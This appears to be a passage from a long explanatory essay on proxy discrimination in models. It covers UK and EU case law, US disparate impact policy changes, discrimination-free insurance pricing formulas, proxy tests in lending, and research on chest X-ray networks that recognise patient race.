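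The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to show why the assessment disadvantaged their group. The Supreme Court held that they only had to show that it did and that they had failed it themselves. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, gave the example of a requirement to hold a high chess grade. This would put women at a disadvantage because they have on average achieved lower grades than men, even though nobody agrees why.

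An opaque model is in much the same position as that assessment. Claimants would need its results for each group, but not its code or an explanation of how it reached them. The employer could reply that a particular person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test, or that the test was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

In a second case decided with Essop, the cause of the pay gap was known. Muslim prison chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian ones £33,811, because pay rose with length of service and the Prison Service had given Muslims no salaried posts before 2002. The court held that this could be indirect discrimination even though the cause was not peculiar to Muslims. The chaplain who sued still lost, because the employment tribunal had accepted the employer's justification that it was moving gradually to a shorter pay scale. A lender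 that uses length of credit history might face a similar claim from people who had been unable to borrow earlier.

Such claims depend on figures for each group, which a company that records neither race nor age may not have.

Lady Hale also wrote that this indirect discrimination case would have been closer to direct discrimination if every minority or older candidate had failed, because the assessment would then have been a proxy for race or age.

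### Two accounts of proxy discrimination

Weerts and colleagues derive a two-part framework from the European cases. Under this framework, a model discriminates directly if it contains a criterion inextricably linked to a trait and its use of that criterion leads to worse treatment. They conclude that the link must be deterministic, so a correlation is not enough and there must be a reason why the person would not have met the criterion without the trait. The criterion must also significantly influence the result, though it need not be the main cause.

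Weerts and colleagues illustrate the link with US census records from 1994. The category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. The researchers consider both categories almost certainly inseparable from sex, because the words refer to it. The match is perfect for people from Laos, all 23 of whom are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the researchers doubt that a court would accept this link. The sample is tiny, and it is hard to argue that these people would have come from another country if their race had been different.

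A combination of features can also qualify. If a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year, attendance at the school identifies men only if it was before that year. Weerts and colleagues call this a complex proxy, and say it is not yet clear how many such combinations courts will consider. An examiner can test whether a model uses a simple proxy by changing the proxy and seeing whether the decision changes. This is much harder with photographs, where skin colour is spread over many pixels that also carry other information. The framework is meant to raise warnings, and passing it does not prove that a model is lawful.

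Prince and Schwarcz start instead with why a feature is useful. In their version of the life insurance example, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have access to genetic tests. Membership is still a proxy for genes, but charging members more also disadvantages African Americans. They would not call membership a proxy for race if it predicted claims just as well among people of the same race. They describe that racial effect as "merely fortuitous".

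The accounts can give different results for the same rule. In the James case, pensionable age was useful to the council because it identified pensioners, so the rule was probably not proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, yet the House of Lords found direct discrimination. The accounts also have different legal consequences, because Weerts and colleagues describe direct discrimination, which leaves almost no room for justification, while Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a form of disparate impact.

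### A proxy that is right 80% of the time

Most features a model uses predict a trait much less reliably than "husband" predicts sex. Suppose two groups are equal in size, 80% of one and 20% of the other have some feature, and a bank's model refuses a loan to everyone who has it. Four in five of the people refused then belong to the first group.

Under the British test this is not direct discrimination, because a fifth of the people refused are outside the group. Weerts and colleagues' deterministic test should lead to the same result. A district where 80% of residents are Roma is also a partial proxy, but under the CHEZ judgment a company that singles it out because of those residents discriminates directly. The percentage is then only evidence of why the company singled out the district.

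The "but for" test is harder to apply. An applicant might truthfully say that she would not have the feature that led to her refusal if she belonged to the other group. A short woman could say the same about a minimum height, but Lady Hale used height requirements as a standard example of indirect discrimination. The test therefore needs a further limit, and Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no British or EU court has treated it as sufficient alone.

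For Prince and Schwarcz, the 80% figure does not settle the matter either. These invented default rates show why:

| Share who default | Only the group matters | Only the feature matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group, with the feature | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| In the group, without it | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Outside the group, with the feature | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| Outside the group, without it | 10% | 12% | 11% |
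| **Everyone with the feature** | **18%** | **18%** | **18%** |
| **Everyone without it** | **12%** | **12%** | **12%** |

The bank sees only the last two rows, so it would build the same model and refuse the same people in all three situations. When only the group matters, the feature predicts nothing among people of the same group, and using it is proxy discrimination. Using the feature is not proxy discrimination when only the feature matters, because it predicts equally well inside and outside the group. When both matter, half of the six-point difference comes from group membership. Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part" covers that case, but Hellman's stricter reading of their test does not. A bank that does not know who belongs to the group cannot tell which column describes its customers.

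The law review article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on a variable's proxy power as courts and developers learn more. A cap would be easier to apply than a search for a perfect link. But it would treat all three columns alike, as would any numerical test of proxy capacity, such as Sharma's.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

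Under US constitutional law, intention decides whether a proxy counts as the trait itself. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. Hellman takes the case to mean that a neutral criterion is a proxy for sex only if the state uses it in order to select by sex. In 1990 the House of Lords held that motive was irrelevant.

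Disparate impact law used to make up for some of this, because it let agencies challenge a practice for its effects. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible. Several agencies have since changed their rules.

The largest change for models is in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal statute on credit discrimination, as not allowing disparate impact claims. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using the theory in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

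Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* describes how the Justice Department ended disparate impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. The health department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules on 24 July 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. HR Dive reports a Justice Department opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment, under Title VII, are unconstitutional.

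None of these steps repeals a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under Title VII in 1971 and under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and the bureau acknowledged both decisions, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes. Workers and tenants can still bring these claims. Borrowers are in a weaker position because the credit statute lacks Title VII's phrase "otherwise adversely affect". According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, no federal appeals court has clearly settled whether borrowers can sue over disparate impact, and the courts, not the bureau, will decide. Patients cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI's regulations, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision bars private plaintiffs from doing so.

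State law in California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognises disparate impact in lending, according to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026). Lenders in those states therefore still have to examine their models' effects. State attorneys general were among the most vocal opponents of the credit rule and intend to use their own powers, according to the compliance blog Mortgage FAQs (2026).

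In federal enforcement, the definition of disparate treatment now decides many cases that disparate impact would once have covered. If unintentional proxy discrimination is only a kind of disparate impact, as Prince and Schwarcz classify it, an agency that stops pursuing disparate impact also stops pursuing this discrimination. The claim can still proceed as disparate treatment if a court accepts that a model which reconstructs race and acts on it is treating people by race. Husch Blackwell includes proxy claims under disparate treatment, but a learned policy is unlikely to provide the direct evidence of intent that the bureau now seeks.

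The administration does object to proxies that are chosen on purpose. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum from Attorney General Pam Bondi, under which neutral criteria are unlawful if an organisation designs or applies them to help or harm people based on a protected trait. Under that wording, a university could be in breach if it favours applicants from certain places in order to admit more minority students, but a lender would not be if its model learns a racial proxy without anyone intending it.

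Supporters of the retreat argue that disparate impact liability ignores intent and pushes organisations towards decisions based on race. The Justice Department makes this argument about employers, who may adjust their decisions to avoid being sued over a racial gap in outcomes. This is a real risk, because equalising outcomes is cheaper than defending a hiring test with statistics. The bureau makes a narrower argument about credit, which is that Congress did not write disparate impact into that statute, whatever its merits.

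Opponents reply that the order itself is unlawful, as a former administrative judge at the federal employment agency told HR Dive. They can also answer the argument about race-based decisions by pointing out that disparate impact law does not require equal numbers, since an employer can keep a test that is job-related and necessary. Lady Hale similarly wrote in Essop that there is "no shame" in having to justify a practice.

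The argument from intent is weakest for machine-learning models because they have no intentions. A law based only on the bank's intentions would clear the bank in all three columns of the loan example, including the one where the feature predicts default only because it reveals who belongs to the group.

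## Insurance and credit: removing a trait's influence by formula

Insurers and lenders have worked under bans on using sex or race for much longer than carmakers have, and their records show how such a ban affects a model. A large motor insurer sets many prices each year and sees which customers claim, whereas a fleet of self-driving cars may face only a few fatal dilemmas. Economists and actuaries have found a formula that keeps a feature's own predictive power and removes the part that comes from its link with a protected trait. The formula works on any predicted average, so an engineer could apply it to estimates of injury as well as estimates of claims.

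### The end of sex-based premiums in Europe

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums. It let member states exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and every member state allowed sex-based pricing for at least one kind of insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, and two individuals challenged the Belgian exemption. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive's exemption provision invalid from 21 December 2012, because an exception with no time limit defeated the directive's purpose. From that date, insurers could no longer use accurate statistics to justify a sex-based premium.

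The judgment dealt only with sex itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to keep using factors that correlate with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". A motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not base prices on the driver's height or weight. The guidelines add that the judgment does not affect the use of age or disability.

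This test sorts features into two kinds, but many features belong to both. A powerful engine may make accidents worse, and men are also more likely to drive powerful cars. A blind model gives engine power a single weight that reflects both facts, and the guidelines do not specify how much of that weight an insurer may keep.

### What happened to prices after the bans

Before the ruling, a research paper from the British insurers' trade association, ABI (2010), warned that proxies could keep prices from being neutral even if sex were removed from the list of rating factors.

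Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, used about 36,000 policies that a German motor insurer sold in 2011, before the ban, to estimate its effect. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. The difference nearly vanished in middle age, and from the late sixties women paid more. The researchers reconstructed the insurer's prices with a statistical model, then refitted it without sex. The correlation between modelled and actual prices fell only from 0.838 to 0.836.

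They took this as a sign that other variables had absorbed part of the effect of sex, but it could equally mean that sex had mattered little for most customers. The results by age are more informative. Deleting sex gave middle-aged drivers almost the same prices as a method that blocks proxies altogether, but the two methods gave different prices for young and old drivers, most of all for young women. Engine power was also most closely linked to sex among drivers aged 21 to 25. However, Aseervatham and colleagues modelled how insurers would probably respond to the ban; they did not observe prices after it.

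Demirci (2022), in *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination*, did observe them in California, which in January 2019 banned motor insurers from using sex to set prices. Most US states make insurers file their pricing rules, so Demirci could see the weights as well as the prices. Insurers rated cars popular with young men as about 7% riskier than cars that all groups were equally likely to drive before the ban, and about 14% riskier afterwards. Owners of pickup trucks, one of the vehicles associated with young men, paid about 9% more after the ban, whatever their age or sex.

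The ban still did much of what its supporters wanted. Young men in California had been paying about 14% more than young women, and Demirci's estimates of how much the gap shrank range from 4 to 8 percentage points. The permitted features together explained only 16% of the variation in who was a young man, so they could not fully replace sex.

Demirci labelled the draft preliminary. The pickup result compares Californian prices before and after the ban without a second state as a control, so a rise in the cost of pickup accidents around 2019 would produce the same result. The change in the filed weights is better evidence, although it too could partly reflect new claims data.

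In Britain, the gap between men's and women's car premiums grew much wider in the years after the ban, as insurers put more weight on mileage, claims, convictions and occupation, according to the blog post *sheilas wheels within sheilas wheels*. The post adds that nobody really knows why. The gap could widen even if insurers were not using proxies for sex. Mileage and convictions describe how a person drives, and if men drive more dangerously on average, measuring this better would raise their premiums. Occupation is more doubtful, because it may predict claims mainly by indicating the driver's sex. To tell these explanations apart, a regulator needs to know how well each feature would predict claims if it carried no information about sex.

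### A price that does not infer the trait

Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) proposed a formula for removing a trait's influence and illustrated it with an American system that profiles unemployed workers. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, gave essentially the same method a general mathematical form.

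Let x stand for everything an insurer may use about a customer, and d for the protected trait. Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with those features and that trait. A blind model never receives d, but if it fits the data well it will charge

blind price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of d, and P(d | x) is the probability of each value among customers with features x. That probability is an inference about the trait. Nobody has to program it, because it is already contained in the average cost of people with features x.

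The corrected price replaces the inference with fixed weights:

corrected price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × w(d).

The weights w(d) are the same for every customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls each group's share of all customers the most natural choice of weights. In practice, the insurer trains a model on data that include sex, uses it to predict what each customer would cost as a woman and as a man, and averages the two predictions using the same weights for everyone.

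Suppose women cost an insurer 100 a year and men 200, whatever their job. Half the customers are women, and each customer works in one of two jobs, the first 90% female and the second 10% female.

| | Mostly female job | Mostly male job |
|---|---|---|
| Blind price | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 190 |
| Corrected price | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 |

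The job has no effect on costs, yet the blind price depends heavily on it. Women pay 118 on average and men pay 182, so 64 of the original difference of 100 remains under the ban. A woman in the mostly male job does worst, paying 190 although she costs 100, because the model prices her as someone who is probably a man. Under the corrected price, everyone pays 150.

The correction preserves price differences that the job itself causes. If the mostly male job also adds 40 to the costs of anyone who holds it, the blind prices become 110 and 230, a difference of 120. The corrected prices are 150 and 190, a difference of 40. The insurer can therefore keep a feature like engine power and charge only for what that feature itself adds to costs, which is more precise than the Commission's division of features into permitted and forbidden ones.

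Lindholm and colleagues give an example with invented health insurance data, in which women claim more often than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. A model blind to sex predicts 0.229 claims a year for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker, so it charges smokers 30% more. The corrected figures are 0.200 and 0.184, a difference of 9%. Most of the original gap arose because smokers were mostly women. If smoking were instead more common among men, who claim less, a blind model would charge smokers too little, and the correction would raise their price.

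The same calculation works for the pedestrians with walking frames, whose predicted risk of death in a collision was 29.5%, against 17.5% for people without a frame. The corrected estimate is the simple average of the 30% risk for old pedestrians and the 10% risk for young ones. Everyone is therefore assigned a 20% risk, so the frame no longer affects the car's path. The engineers would need injury records that include age to train the model, but the car would not have to estimate anyone's age on the road.

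Prince and Schwarcz list possible remedies for proxy discrimination, including a legal requirement that firms use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

### What the correction costs

An insurer cannot calculate μ(x, d) without knowing d for at least a good sample of its customers. The correction therefore requires information that many privacy rules and cautious lawyers discourage companies from collecting. For sex in the EU this is a small obstacle, because the European Commission still lets insurers collect it to assess their overall risk, as long as it doesn't affect individual premiums. But few insurers hold reliable records of race. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers insurers that cannot access the trait directly and work from a privatised version. One way to produce such data is to change some answers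 at random with a known probability, so that the insurer can estimate totals for each group but cannot trust any single record.

The correction also makes prices less accurate. In the example with two jobs and no job effect, prices based on sex match each person's expected cost exactly. Blind prices are off by 18 on average, and corrected prices by 50. This loss comes from fully enforcing the ban. If insurers can't charge men more for being men, some people must pay more than their expected cost and others less.

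Insurers have little reason to accept the loss voluntarily. If one company charges everyone 150 and a rival charges the blind prices, people in the mostly female job will move to the rival and pay 110. The first company is left with people in the mostly male job, who pay 150 each but cost 190 on average. Aseervatham and colleagues therefore expected insurers simply to delete sex, as long as the law forbids only its direct use. A regulator that wants corrected prices would have to require them of every company at once. Even then, customers who cost less than they pay might buy less cover, though some economists cited in the German study think the danger of this adverse selection is exaggerated.

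Corrected prices may also bring in too little money overall. In the smoking example, they cover 110.77 of the 112 expected claims. Lindholm and colleagues close the gap by giving women a weight of 48.3%, slightly more than their 44.8% share of customers. The weights still do not depend on whether a customer smokes, so they allow no inference about sex.

The problem is harder when some combinations of feature and trait do not exist. If one of the features is a degree from a women's college, the formula requires an estimate of what a man with that degree would cost, and there is no data to base it on. The insurer must drop the feature or make an assumption that nobody can check, for example that men's costs differ from women's by the same percentage whatever their education. Tests that switch a person's trait have the same problem, as in the German credit data, which includes no single women.

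A corrected price can also fail the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed a model free of proxy discrimination that fails three common tests. The version of the job example in which the mostly male job adds 40 shows how a corrected price can fail two of them. Women pay 154 on average and men 186, so prices are not equal across groups. Among people who pay 150, a woman's expected cost is 100 and a man's is 200, so the same price does not mean the same expected cost. An auditor using these tests would report discrimination in a model built to avoid it. In the terms used for the swerving car, the correction is meant to satisfy the influence reading but can fail the outcome reading.

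### Testing one feature at a time

Lenders more often try to keep proxies out of the model than to correct its output. Sharma describes earlier interviews in which lending staff said they sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and complained that regulators give them no concrete measure for doing so. In November 2026 he published a test meant to provide that measure. He works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

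The test measures a feature's proxy capacity by its most revealing value. A lender divides the feature into ranges, such as tenths of the distribution of incomes, and finds the range with the largest share of people from a given group. If that share reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy. The threshold is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence that the lender has decided to treat as too much. B uses the same scale as the strength of the clues about pedestrians. Sharma uses B = 19 as an illustration:

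| Group's share of the population | Share within one range that triggers the test (B = 19) | Strength of evidence needed to reach a flat 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 614 |
| 20% | 83% | 76 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 80% | 99% | 4.75 |

The last column shows why the threshold has to vary. If a lender flagged only values that identify a group with 95% certainty, small minorities would get almost no protection. To count as a proxy for the 3% group, a feature would have to provide evidence of membership more than thirty times as strong as for a group that makes up half the population.

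Checking the range of values where a feature is most revealing also catches features that seem harmless on average. In one of Sharma's simulations, a feature singled out members of a group that made up 20% of the population, but only within a small range of values, and carried no information elsewhere. Its peak share was 86%, above the 83% threshold. Yet it scored only 0.52 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two groups overall, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

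A lender that finds a proxy can keep it and train a second model to adjust it until no range of its values reveals too much about the trait. A simple adjustment would be to cap the recorded length of credit histories, so that a very long one no longer identifies an old applicant. Sharma tried the method on Californian census data, in which people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately from a catch-all racial category. Deleting education would have made predictions of income less accurate, and several adjusted versions of it avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss.

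The lender chooses the value of B, which can determine whether a variable passes. The education variable failed only because Sharma set B at 3 for that experiment. At 19 it would have passed easily. The job in the insurance example would also have passed at 19, because a job that is 90% female in an evenly divided population has a strength of only 9. Yet that job preserved 64% of the price difference between men and women.

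The test also does not measure how the model uses the feature. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, counts part of a model as a proxy only if it is both closely correlated with the trait and influential on the output. Sharma's test checks only the correlation, so a lender can run it before building any model. The result can show that a feature encodes the trait, but not that the feature affects a decision.

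Its largest gap concerns combinations of clues. The three clues about pedestrians, with a strength of 3 each, would pass separately at B = 19, but their combined strength is 27, so they would fail together. Sharma acknowledges this and suggests such combinations may be essential for predicting who repays, if creditworthiness differs between groups. He leaves them to disparate impact testing, which has been a weaker safeguard in US lending since the federal credit rule changed in July 2026.

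A lender could instead train a model to predict the trait from all the features, as Ceccon and colleagues do. This detects combinations of features that reveal the trait, but it doesn't show which feature to remove. The discrimination-free formula avoids this problem by keeping every feature and correcting the price.

### Colorado's rules and estimates of race

Colorado tried to make insurers test for discrimination with Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021. The law covers outside consumer data, such as credit histories and shopping habits, and the models that insurers build on that data. Insurers may not use either in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression, but the law does not list age.

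Under the statute, unfair discrimination includes using data that correlate with a listed trait and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, if the outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses. An insurer can therefore defend a gap in prices that matches a gap in claims. In the example where only sex affects costs, the blind prices of 110 and 190 exactly match the average claims in each job. The statute might permit those prices even though job is only a proxy for sex and the discrimination-free formula would not allow them.

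A 2023 regulation from the state's Division of Insurance required life insurers to set up internal controls over such data and models, and the division extended it to private car and health insurers in 2025. Under a draft testing regulation from September 2023, life insurers would compare approval rates and premiums across racial and ethnic groups after allowing for certain permitted factors. If a statistically significant gap reached 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums for the same amount of cover, they would have to examine the individual variables.

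Insurers rarely know their customers' race, and the statute does not require them to ask. Under the draft, they were to estimate it from first names, surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. Lenders use the same method or an older version without first names. The estimate is itself a proxy for race, created deliberately to look for other proxies.

The estimate multiplies clues together, as described for pedestrians. To keep the example to two groups, suppose 30% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 70% are white, so the odds that the customer is Black are 3 to 7. If Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the customer's neighbourhood, the odds become 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. If the customer's first name is also twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds become 18 to 7, or 72%. The method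 assumes that names and addresses are independent within each group, which is only roughly true.

Errors in these estimates tend to hide proxies. In Sharma's example, a group makes up half the population, and an estimator gives every member a 0.9 probability of belonging to it and everyone else 0.1. If 95% of the people in some range of a feature's values belong to the group, the estimated share is only 86%, and the feature passes a test it should fail. His remedy is to lower the test's threshold to 86%. To do this, a lender has to know how wrong the estimates are, which it can measure only on a sample of people whose race it knows.

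The same errors can make a gap in outcomes look smaller. If the groups are equal in size and that estimator's errors are unrelated to who gets approved, a true gap of 6 percentage points in approvals would appear as 4.8. An insurer with that gap would have no duty to look further, even though the true gap is above Colorado's proposed 5-point trigger.

Errors can exaggerate a gap too, especially if the insurer assigns each person to the most likely group instead of keeping the probabilities. For example, suppose an insurer serves two districts of equal size, one 80% Black and the other 80% white, and it rejects everyone in the first and accepts everyone in the second. It accepts 20% of Black applicants and 80% of white ones, but an analyst who guesses race from the district alone would report 0% and 100%.

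Sharma's correction assumes that, among people of the same race, the estimator's errors do not vary with the feature being tested. This assumption fails for postcodes, because the estimator uses people's addresses to guess their race. A lender that relies on estimated race therefore cannot properly test whether postcode stands in for race, although postcode is the feature people most often suspect of doing so.

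## X-ray models that can tell a patient's race

Under Colorado's draft rule, insurers would estimate race from names and addresses, which are obvious clues. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can also identify a patient's self-reported race almost perfectly from a chest X-ray. Radiologists had widely believed that nobody could tell race from a medical scan, so a diagnostic model given only the scan had seemed certain to ignore race. Researchers can still only partly explain the result, and they disagree about whether diagnostic models use the information about race in the scan.

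### How well the networks identified race

Gichoya and colleagues used nine datasets. Three contained chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in total, and the others contained chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which was Asian, Black or White for the chest X-rays and Black or White for the other images. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen person outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

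| Scan | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC on patients from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |

The scores on other sources matter most, because a network that had only learned one hospital's habits should have failed there.

The researchers then gave simple models the suspected clues without the image, to see whether those clues could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diseases gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. Breast density and age gave 0.61, well below the 0.81 from the mammograms themselves. Bone density did not explain the result either, since networks still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 in two datasets after the researchers clipped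 the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the recorded labels suggest, unless balancing the data left too few images to train on.

The models could also identify race from heavily degraded images. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance. Adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays, yet networks trained on them still identified race well. A ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole, so a developer who wanted to remove information about race would not know which part of the image to remove.

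Gichoya and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They had shown that a network trained to identify race can do so, but this does not establish that a network trained to find pneumonia relies on race.

### Where the signal comes from

Later studies mostly point to how hospitals take and process images as the explanation, more than to anatomy. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues discarded each image's structure and kept only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. Models could still identify race from these counts.

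*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) traced a large part of the signal to technical settings such as the view (whether the beam enters the chest from the front or the back). Staff often use the front view at the bedside for patients too ill to stand. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays, the view is a proxy for race. Lotter's result casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that two of their hospitals took X-rays in the same way regardless of the patient's race.

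*RadDiff* (2026) presents software that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and also attributes race prediction largely to causes outside biology. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at other institutions, but predicted race much less well, apparently by relying on known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

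None of these studies fully explains an AUC of 0.97. But if the X-ray view accounts for much of it, a hospital can address that part without understanding the rest.

### Encoded and used

A model can encode a trait in its internal state without using it in its decisions. A typical X-ray network turns the image into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the common DenseNet-121 design. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for a disease. To *probe* the network, researchers freeze it, remove the last layer and train a small new classifier to predict race from the same list. Gichoya and colleagues did this with disease models and found that the new classifier could predict race.

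A successful probe shows that the network encodes race. It cannot show use, because the new classifier has weights of its own. Consider an invented network whose list contains only two numbers:

| Patient | First number | Second number | Sum (disease score) | Difference (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
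| Healthy, group B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The disease layer adds the two numbers, and patients with the same health get the same score whatever their group. The probe subtracts the second number from the first and identifies every patient's group correctly. A developer could not fix this by deleting the number for race, because neither number represents race on its own. Deleting the first number would make an ill patient from group A look the same as a healthy patient from group B.

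Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed that real probes have this weakness. They probed several networks for race on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford. For identifying Black patients, the AUC was 0.78 with a disease detection network trained on all patients and 0.79 with one trained only on White patients. It was also 0.78 with a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which could not have learned to look for race in X-rays. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67. Glocker and colleagues concluded that a network that uses race must give a positive probe result, but that a positive result doesn't prove the network uses race. In practice, a small probe can also miss information, so negative results need careful interpretation too.

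### The evidence on use

A gap in error rates between groups does not prove that a model uses race either. On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, Glocker and colleagues' model wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients who had a finding and 19% of White ones. But the Black patients were younger and more often healthy. When the researchers resampled the test data to equalise age, disease rates and group sizes, the figures became 21% and 20%. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the model detected in 80% of affected Black patients and 85% of White ones. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, though they warned that their methods could miss a weak effect.

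For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, varying the disease, the trait, the training method and its settings. They measured each model's fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of missed illness, and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between young and old patients. Models that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising clear X-rays, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting collapsed lungs.

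Yang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it, because a training setting could strengthen the encoding and widen the gap without one causing the other. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a more direct test, in which researchers deliberately vary how strongly a model encodes a trait and check whether its fairness changes.

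Several methods corrected the gaps at the original hospital. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients, and corrected models closed it with similar overall accuracy. But when the researchers tested the models on data from other hospitals, the models often lost their fairness even though they stayed accurate. Across 16 combinations of disease and trait, the gap at the original hospital was negatively correlated with the gap elsewhere in five, and only weakly positively correlated in three more. One model trained at Stanford had practically no gap between the sexes there. In Boston, it wrongly cleared ill women 3.2 points more often than ill men, because the error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

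A fairness test at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model will be fair at another. Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such models on outside data. They also found that choosing the models that encoded least about the trait worked better than choosing those that were fairest on their original data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and trait, the models that encoded least had smaller fairness gaps on average. Weak encoding can thus be a useful sign of fairness, even though a model can encode a trait without using it.

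The most direct measurements come from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They took the internal states of six large image models for 230,697 Boston X-rays and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a trait. They then retrained a classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how far its AUC fell.

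| Trait | AUC of a probe for the trait | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers relied least on sex, even though it was the trait the models encoded best. They relied more on heart failure, which causes visible changes on an X-ray. This is good evidence that a classifier can be accurate without linear information about race. It is weaker evidence that a particular classifier does not use race, because Kim and colleagues retrained theirs after the removal, and a retrained classifier can make up the loss from other features. The fall in AUC also doesn't show how many diagnoses changed, since race could raise some patients' scores and lower others' while leaving overall accuracy about the same.

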